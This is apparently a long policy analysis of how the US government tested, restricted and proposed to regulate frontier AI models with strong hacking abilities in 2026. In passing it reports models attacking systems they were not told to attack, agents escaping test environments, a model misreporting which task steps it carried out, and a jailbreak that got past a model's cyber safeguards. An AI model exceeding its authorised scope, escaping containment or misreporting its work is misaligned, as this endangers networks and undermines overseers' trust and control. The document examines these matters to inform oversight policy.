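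The threat of exclusion could still influence a developer that depends on defence sales. Anthropic told Lin that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It kept its two limits anyway, and in November, with only the narrower ban in force, it went public valued at almost $2 trillion. A small company with mostly military customers would find it harder to refuse. In this case, the Pentagon used the threat to press Anthropic to drop its limits and did not ask for stronger protection against hacking.

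Exclusion could be more useful against a model that misbehaves inside defence systems. A model that attacks systems it was not told to attack, as several did during security tests, would be dangerous on a military network whatever its developer intended. The Pentagon could exclude such a model without proving bad intent under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, but probably not under Lin's reading of section 3252. Katsas's remark at the May hearing that a model may be "unpredictable" applies better to this danger than to a dispute over contract terms.

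Even then, a designation would be too slow to stop an attack in progress, so the network's operators would have to disconnect the model themselves. The designation would be useful for keeping contractors from reintroducing the model through their software.

Exclusion, like the June export order, takes a tool away from defenders. If a contracting officer orders a company to keep Claude out of a weapons programme, the company's engineers can no longer use Claude to look for flaws in that programme's code and have to rely on another developer's model.

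## Voluntary testing before release and shared repair of flaws

Officials who can test a model before its release can warn defenders and ask for better safeguards without taking away a product that people already use. They need the developer's help because only the developer has the unreleased model. Some supporters of voluntary testing also distrust officials with the power to forbid releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May 2026 that the government did not need this power, since the leading developers were already submitting their models. It feared that officials would block releases to win political concessions.

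The weakness of the voluntary approach is that a company can refuse, or hand over its model too late for the results to matter.

### Testing agreements with five developers

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations. It can report a problem to the developer and to other agencies, but it cannot block a release.

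CAISI's standing inside the government is uncertain. In the week that Fable 5 came out, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a White House directive curbing the centre. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the directive as a serious loss of power, but CAISI reportedly still ran the review of OpenAI's next model a few weeks later.

By October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That month it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents escape their test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies recommend that a developer confirm it has contained the agents before letting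 them resume work, and that it notify the government.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after weeks of argument inside the administration. A draft from May asked developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release, Axios reported. Trump withdrew an earlier version over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

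The final text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon.
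3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen important infrastructure.

The order not only cut the May draft's 90 days to 30 but made the period a maximum instead of a minimum, so a developer that gave the NSA three days would still comply. The 30 days also end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

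Developers can choose whether to hand over a model, but the NSA decides whether to classify it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA would use "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026). The agency has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". In practice, it needs their cooperation to test a model before release, but it could test one already on public sale without asking.

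The order gives the decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. The NSA knows more about breaking into networks than any civilian office. But it also wants the best hacking tools for its own spying, and outsiders have no way to check its judgement.

Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for developing or releasing a model. The clause gives developers limited protection because it applies only to section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that other laws give to departments, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also rules out lawsuits based on the order, so a developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

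Trump gave up little by including the clause. He could not lawfully have created a licensing system without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, as Just Security explains. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the classified tests nevertheless give the government what a compulsory system would need first, a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

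### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

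The White House decided to show the framework's text only to companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, so everyone else has had to rely on leaks. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It has evidently not stopped all such sharing, because Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

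Keeping the tests and the threshold secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an adversary could learn what worries the NSA. Neither reason applies to rules about who may see a model and how the government must protect it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but defended the decision not to publish it.

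People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Nolan reports that developers should submit a model in nearly its final form and that officials from several agencies review it. Reviewing a nearly finished model avoids wasting time on a version that will change, but leaves less time to correct a serious problem before launch.

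During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to include the developer's own staff. If she is right, this restriction is the most demanding part of the framework, because companies use their unreleased models for their own research. It would also cover companies' internal use of powerful models before release, which most oversight proposals ignore.

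The framework does not cover open-weight models. The risk alone would suggest including them, since a test before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. The administration may have thought a review pointless because the best open models are mostly Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, noted the overlap between open and Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), which reports experts' concern that the framework could give Chinese competitors an advantage.

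American companies that publish open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a possible delay of 30 days. But some fear that a bank or hospital will prefer a closed model that appears to have government approval. They also do not know whether they could choose to submit a model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework's text published. This demand seems justified, because a company that has not seen the rules cannot prepare for them, while three of its largest competitors helped to write them.

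### What the reviews have produced

The first big test came before the framework existed. On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. A source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. Instead, it began the next day with a small group, about 20 organisations according to AlgeriaTech, and gave the government their names. AlgeriaTech, citing The Next Web, also reports that CAISI staff tested the model directly. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead a day later. The public waited 13 days, less than the order's maximum.

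OpenAI complied with the request but disliked the precedent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI's own announcement was milder. The company wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but did not make clear whether officials chose the partners, vetoed some, or only read the list.

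| Model | Government's part | What the public knows of the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | CAISI tested it; officials asked for a limited first release | Approved on 8 July for general release |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave the government access before release | No findings |
| GPT-6 Astra | The administration reviewed it before release | No findings; OpenAI released it in early September |
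| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | OpenAI cancelled it under its own standards |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Unknown for the United States; Britain's AISI tested the underlying model | No US findings; Anthropic released both in November |

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case since the framework was finished. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and called it a "productive process", but did not say what officials found or asked for.

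OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release itself. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in the model, and a White House official said the company had volunteered its plan to delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at that level. During one evaluation, the model had found two zero-days and used them in a chain of exploits. OpenAI reported that after new training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, the company limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

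In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps of a task it had carried out, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). So OpenAI's own standards led to both of the delays it announced after the framework was ready. Officials may have influenced the delays in private, but neither has been publicly attributed to the government.

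The contrast between GPT-5.6 and Astra is hard to explain from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol not to have reached the company's critical threshold, yet the government asked for a restricted launch. Astra did reach the threshold, and no similar request became public. Officials may have found Astra's safeguards much better, OpenAI's own limits may have satisfied them in advance, or they may still have been improvising in June. Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews made either model safer.

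The US government could publish more about its reviews without helping attackers, as Britain's AISI does. In a short notice, the NSA or CAISI could state how long a review lasted, whether the developer changed anything as a result, and whether the testers were satisfied.

### How voluntary the process is

Two weeks before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI's executives told reporters that the voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a news article republished by the University of Georgia. OpenAI was therefore agreeing to a request that no published process covered, from the same department that had just stopped a competitor's models.

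Critics with very different politics call this de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues this from the left. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that the Trump administration acts in secret and has a record of punishing its opponents. Officials could in theory give one political party early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other without the public finding out, though there is no evidence that anyone has done this.

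On the right, an essay in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation that the order had created compulsory approval. Adam Thierer of R Street told Nolan that the administration was creating something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's rules. Thierer's agreement with Conner about the problem is more persuasive because Thierer opposes regulation, while Conner wants Congress to write it.

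The case for calling the process voluntary rests mostly on Astra. Altman said of the review, "we of course did it", and wanted closer work with testing bodies in several countries as models improve. OpenAI also has its own reasons to take part. Morrison Foerster notes that a developer which engages early can help shape the group of trusted partners and build credibility with security agencies. A company can also tell nervous customers that it has been tested. But OpenAI may have to pass the review again, so its praise is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

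The pressure on Anthropic was more direct. Lutnick could enforce its promises of 30 June by reimposing the controls, so they resemble the conditions of a licence. However, a licensing statute would normally set out what the company has to do and how it can appeal. Anthropic has also committed to giving federal officials advance access to threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). That could be useful whatever Anthropic's motive, because a developer can see misuse of its models that no agency can.

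A third arrangement, described in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, depends less on officials. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties and no agency supervises it.

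The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord. The libertarian institute would rather have companies choose their own auditors than need a government licence, because detailed rules can become outdated and discourage new products. It argues that the accord may have some force, since the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. It concedes, however, that the accord leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may still intervene. Outside audits can catch a careless developer, but they do not settle what happens when a company and the Commerce Department disagree about a model, as happened in June.

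A developer may decline the review but cannot know what the consequences would be. That uncertainty probably leads developers to submit more models for testing than they would under a purely voluntary system. It also gives officials much of the leverage that the James Madison Institute feared, without the published standards and appeals that a licensing law could provide.

### Early access for defenders

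Officials can learn what a model can do by testing it, but testing does not repair software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was the first large attempt to use the time before a model's general release to repair flaws in software.

In April the White House opposed expanding the programme to 120 organisations, but by June about 150 had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. Either officials dropped their objection or Anthropic went ahead despite it. More partners meant more repairs, but also more organisations whose access could be stolen or lent out.

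Brian Grinstead, the Mozilla engineer who reported that Mythos 5.2 had doubled its predecessor's discovery figures, also said that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler flaws. Both statements can be true, because a stronger model finds flaws that weaker ones missed. According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. If this is typical, defenders would have to repeat the search with every major new model, and those who get the model late will still have flaws that others have fixed.

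Anthropic has since made access easier. Claude Enterprise subscribers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme for vetted users, through a product that scans their code and tracks whether they have fixed the flaws it finds. According to Anthropic's early figures, Fable 5.2 also blocks about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. This should reduce the false alarms that defenders complained about in the summer, though the figure counts all blocks, not just mistaken ones. OpenAI planned a similar sequence for Astra, with a few testers first and more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

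These programmes suit organisations that write software and can pay to search it for flaws. The order of 2 June directed CISA to arrange access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, for other organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

When many organisations search the same software with similar models, they find many of the same flaws. If 20 companies each scan a free software library and report the same 50 flaws, the volunteers who maintain it receive 1,000 reports and have to identify the 950 duplicates before they can decide what to fix first.

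The order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse for this problem by 2 July. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which matter most and coordinate the fixes. In August CISA and the Treasury added software that sorts reports and removes duplicates before the reports reach CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

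Gold Eagle cannot make anyone install a fix. SC Media reported that when Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not named the agency that would run it from day to day or explained how it would protect sensitive data. That protection matters because a central list of serious, unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

The NSA's part in the clearinghouse creates another difficulty, because the agency may want to use unrepaired flaws itself. Nothing in the order bars the NSA from withholding a reported flaw or using it before a fix is ready. Before reporting a flaw, a company might reasonably want a promise that the agency will do neither.

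Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate before volunteering. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the main protections for companies that share information about cyber threats came from a 2015 law, and Congress had authorised them only until 30 September 2026. They were therefore due to expire 11 weeks after the programme began.

Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, called the government's promises overblown, but thought that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. This more modest role would still be worthwhile, because a small utility that can install only five fixes in a week needs to know which ones to choose. The clearinghouse does less to speed up installation.

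### CISA's deadlines and capacity

CISA can give one group, federal civilian agencies, binding directives as well as advice. A 2021 directive usually gave them two weeks to fix newly reported flaws that attackers were already using, but in June CISA set a deadline of three days. An agency that used the full time under both rules would be exposed to each flaw for 11 fewer days.

That gain depends on agencies meeting the deadline without breaking their own systems, and the November failures showed that hurried repairs can break them. The three-day limit also does not bind hospitals, water companies, state governments or software makers, though much of what officials fear would happen on these organisations' networks.

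The order nonetheless gave CISA a large share of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the agency's tasks, most due within 30 days. CISA had to write directives, expand its defensive services, get tools to local operators, help set up the clearinghouse and help design the tests for covered models. It had already lost more than 1,000 employees, and only two months earlier it had lacked access to Mythos Preview.

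The order provides little to close this gap. It makes every task "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the agencies can spend only what Congress has already given them. It tells the government's personnel office to widen one route for hiring cybersecurity specialists, but reserves none of them for CISA. According to *White House Unveils Gold Eagle Cybersecurity Initiative* (Edwards, 2026), the White House built Gold Eagle from existing powers and resources.

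Software can take over some of CISA's work, such as sorting reports, but it cannot easily replace the people who persuade a reluctant utility to shut down a pump for repairs or who visit a hospital after an attack. Local operators need that help more as models find flaws faster.

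## Emergency powers not yet used and proposals for binding law

A developer that refuses voluntary testing risks an export-control letter, but a court may rule that such letters cannot cover hosted models. The government would then have to rely on older emergency powers. Congress wrote most of them with factories, sanctions and radio stations in mind, and no president has used any of them to stop an AI model. They are poorly suited to that purpose, which is one reason legislators and Anthropic have proposed new laws.

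### The Defense Production Act

Of the emergency powers it has not used, the government came closest to using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. When Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on 24 February, officials threatened to invoke the act and use Claude without Anthropic's agreement, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday in favour of the supply-chain designation. The two threats were hard to reconcile. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the designation treated Claude as a danger to defence systems, while an order under the act would have treated it as essential to them.

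Under Title I of the act, the president can move a government order to the front of a company's queue, and agencies do this regularly. He can also compel a company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. These last two powers are largely untested. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible case for demanding the existing Claude on new terms. It would have had more trouble forcing Anthropic to retrain the model, because the act does not clearly cover products a company does not already make.

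Both demands would have required Anthropic to supply more. To stop a model, a president would have to use the allocation power to restrict supply instead, for example by reserving all of the model's computing capacity for approved defenders, leaving none for the public. The act's wording might allow this, but the government has barely used the power since it rationed copper and aluminium in the 1950s, and courts are sceptical when officials claim vast new powers based on vague text. The act also needs periodic renewal, and the extension in force in February ran only to September 2026.

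Ordinary priority orders could still be useful. In April, White House officials worried that new Mythos customers would slow the government's own use of the model. An order giving the government priority on Anthropic's computers would have addressed that concern without keeping the model from anyone else.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support that keeps it in force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Trump nevertheless relied on a broad reading of the act in March to reopen a dormant oil pipeline. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority* (2026) predicted that the courts would decide how broadly the act can be read.

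### Sanctions, import bans, export lists and communications

| Power | Who holds it | What it reaches | Weak point for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president, through departments | Companies' contracts, services and facilities | Built to compel supply; the power to allocate is almost unused |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president; the Treasury runs most sanctions | Dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Exempts informational materials; does not reach purely American use |
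| Executive Order 13873 (2019) | The commerce secretary | Technology from foreign adversaries used in the United States | Aimed at imports, so it misses American models |
| Export listing for model weights | The Commerce Department | Weights sent abroad or shown to foreign staff | Does not clearly cover use over the internet |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president | Radio stations, and wire facilities in war or under threat of war | Would cut off far more than one model |

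Under IEEPA, the president can block foreigners' transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order. Those sanctions are a closer precedent for cutting off a hosted model than the export rules are. But IEEPA exempts informational materials, and federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A model's written answers look at least as much like information as TikTok's videos do. A sanctions order would be easier to defend in court if it named a few foreign intelligence services than if it covered every foreign customer.

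Declaring the emergency would be easier than the steps that follow, because the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, require findings or provide for judicial review, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). In practice, Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency.

Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Department ban companies under a foreign adversary's control from supplying technology to Americans. The department used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It might also be able to use the order to keep American firms from buying access to a Chinese model, but a ban would not stop a criminal who has already downloaded one.

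Commerce could also put model weights back on the export control list. With a listing, unlike a confidential letter, every developer would know in advance what needs a licence. The laboratories' own staff would be affected most. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70 per cent. The share who would need a licence is smaller, since citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Customers would probably be unaffected unless Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act. Together, the listing and that act would give the government a much firmer legal basis for an order like Lutnick's.

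Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close radio stations in a national emergency. If he proclaims a war or the threat of one, he can also close or take over facilities for wire communication. The law is unsettled on whether a data centre counts as such a facility. Even if it does, closing one would also disconnect hospitals and banks that rent computers there, and defenders using the same AI model.

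Sanctions and export listings also do not cover Americans who use a model in the United States. The June shutdown hid this gap, but if developers learn to verify citizenship, an American criminal will keep his access under any export order.

### The case for a statute

None of these laws sets out what evidence justifies stopping a model, how long the stop may last or who reviews it. Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety research group FAR.AI, called the June intervention "very ad hoc" (Axios, *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*). Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, thought it embarrassing that Commerce had to resort to an export law (Mandiner, *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött*, 2026). In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it used (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues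 Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call government by informal pressure "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency, and they doubt a plan from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. They argue that FINRA works because it enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a federal regulator, and that AI has no such laws or regulator.

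State laws fill part of the gap. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent audits. California officials might learn of an escaped hacking agent before the public does. But these laws mainly inform officials and do not provide a quick way to halt a model nationwide.

A statute would also need a technical foundation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties listed in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules depend on tests, thresholds and qualified assessors that do not exist yet. Until they do, a law can require a developer to show that its model is safe, but no one will know how to check.

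### What the proposals would do

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which Warner unveiled in July, would make developers give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the weights and the software needed to run them. But the NSA could not forbid the release or order changes, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). It would send guidance, which the developer could ignore, and the release would not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing.

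A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day warning. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, or about $13.7 million a day, the minimum fine would be less than 1 per cent of daily revenue. The law firm also points out that the bill has no process for disputes over test results. Giving the NSA the weights would also be a problem, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks would have its own copy of every leading model.

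**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill in July. It has the most detailed emergency procedure of any of the proposals and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do so, for example, by helping with a cyber weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

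The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was harmed, so an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would probably count. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes these reports but notes that the government would learn a great deal while being able to act only on very large dangers.

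**Anthropic's proposals.** On 10 June, two days before the export order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners. It proposed compulsory outside testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could speed up those risks. It would let the government block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism.

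Anthropic then privately circulated a weaker draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

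Amodei's essay of 30 November returned to broader government powers. It proposed letting the government block companies' internal training and use of models as well as public releases, and placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) notes that he did not define the "unacceptable risk" that would justify a block. Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

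Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. A summary of their bill defines this partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei still rejects a ban or a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

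Two narrower bills respond to hacking. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

No bill is close to passing. Trump dismissed the industry's September calls for regulation, and any bills this Congress has not passed will lapse in early January. Democrats then take control of the House, where the FRONTIER Act has the best prospects because its sponsors come from both parties and are already rewriting it. The July text would stop states from setting their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but under Trahan's November summary stricter state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can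 Erase State AI* (2026).

The other bills on AI security before Congress in December mainly concern hardware. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei has endorsed three that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. These bills might slow Chinese developers, but would not let anyone stop an American model.

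### A jailbreak three days after release

A developer could give its model to every tester the law requires, pass the tests and release the model. Three days later, a researcher could show officials a jailbreak that gets past its cyber safeguards. This is roughly what happened to Fable 5.

| Design | Who could act | How fast | On what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter, as in June | Commerce Department | Within hours | No published finding needed | Very limited |
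| Warner's bill | Nobody could order a halt; the NSA could advise | When the developer chose | The NSA's own tests | No process set out |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | As soon as the order is served | A preliminary determination at first, a written finding later | Hearing within weeks; a court only after a final order |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | As soon as the judge rules | Proof of a near-term risk above the casualty or damage threshold | A judge weighs the evidence before the halt |
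| Amodei's November outline | The government; no agency named | Not specified | An undefined "unacceptable risk" | A "well-defined administrative process", not yet designed |

Warner's bill would apply only before day 0, so if the NSA missed the jailbreak in its 21 days, the bill would give it no further power. Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait would not help either, because it would delay the model's use in AI research but not its sale to customers. The Sanders and Casar ban would apply only if the model counted as superintelligent, in which case the ban would have prohibited the developer from building it.

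The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act on day 3. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both by stating in writing that the danger was too urgent for either. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and he would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The first order would lapse after 45 days, or 7 days after his ruling if that came sooner. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 3, that order would therefore end by day 40 (3 + 30 + 7). To keep the model off the market for longer, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

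Under this bill, no court could review the secretary's evidence during the first order. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they could have ended before a judge looked at the facts. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was, because the secretary would have had to tell it the basis of the order and what would end it, and prove his case at a hearing.

He could also have written a narrower order that closed the public product but let hospitals and software maintainers keep their access. The bill allows restrictions on particular users, uses or channels of access.

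Whether he could lawfully issue any order depends on what the jailbreak let the model do. If the model could find only minor flaws, as Anthropic said of Amazon's jailbreak, a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage would be very hard to show. If it could produce complete exploit chains against hospitals or power plants, the risk might meet the casualty test. Even a large outage might not meet the damage test, because most of its cost is lost business, and a court might not count cancelled flights as damage to property.

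The bill is unclear about whether it covers help that a rival model also provides. It excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not avoid the bill simply by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers. But help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a freely downloadable model such as Kimi makes the help public. Congress would need to settle this, since the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about the same question.

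Anthropic's October draft would give the developer the most protection. A judge can rule within a day in an emergency, but the department would need enough evidence to persuade the judge, and in June it apparently had little it was willing to show even to Anthropic.

If the model had open weights, all of these designs would fail, and only a decision before release can work for such models. An order under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting in concert with it, but a stranger who downloaded the model on day 1 would still have it.

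### Objections to binding law

In August, David Sacks criticised the plan for an industry body, calling outside testing with government approval a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in line, that China would win, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Sacks is a technology investor, so he has his own interest in light rules.

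Regulatory capture is a real danger, but some bills make it more likely than others. The FRONTIER Act's costliest duty, hiring a verifier, applies only to companies that over three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A start-up would fall far below those thresholds. Anthropic's October draft is a better example of the problem Sacks describes, although it would have helped the company by weakening the law. It set a high threshold for halting a model and, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note, let developers pay the evaluators who check them.

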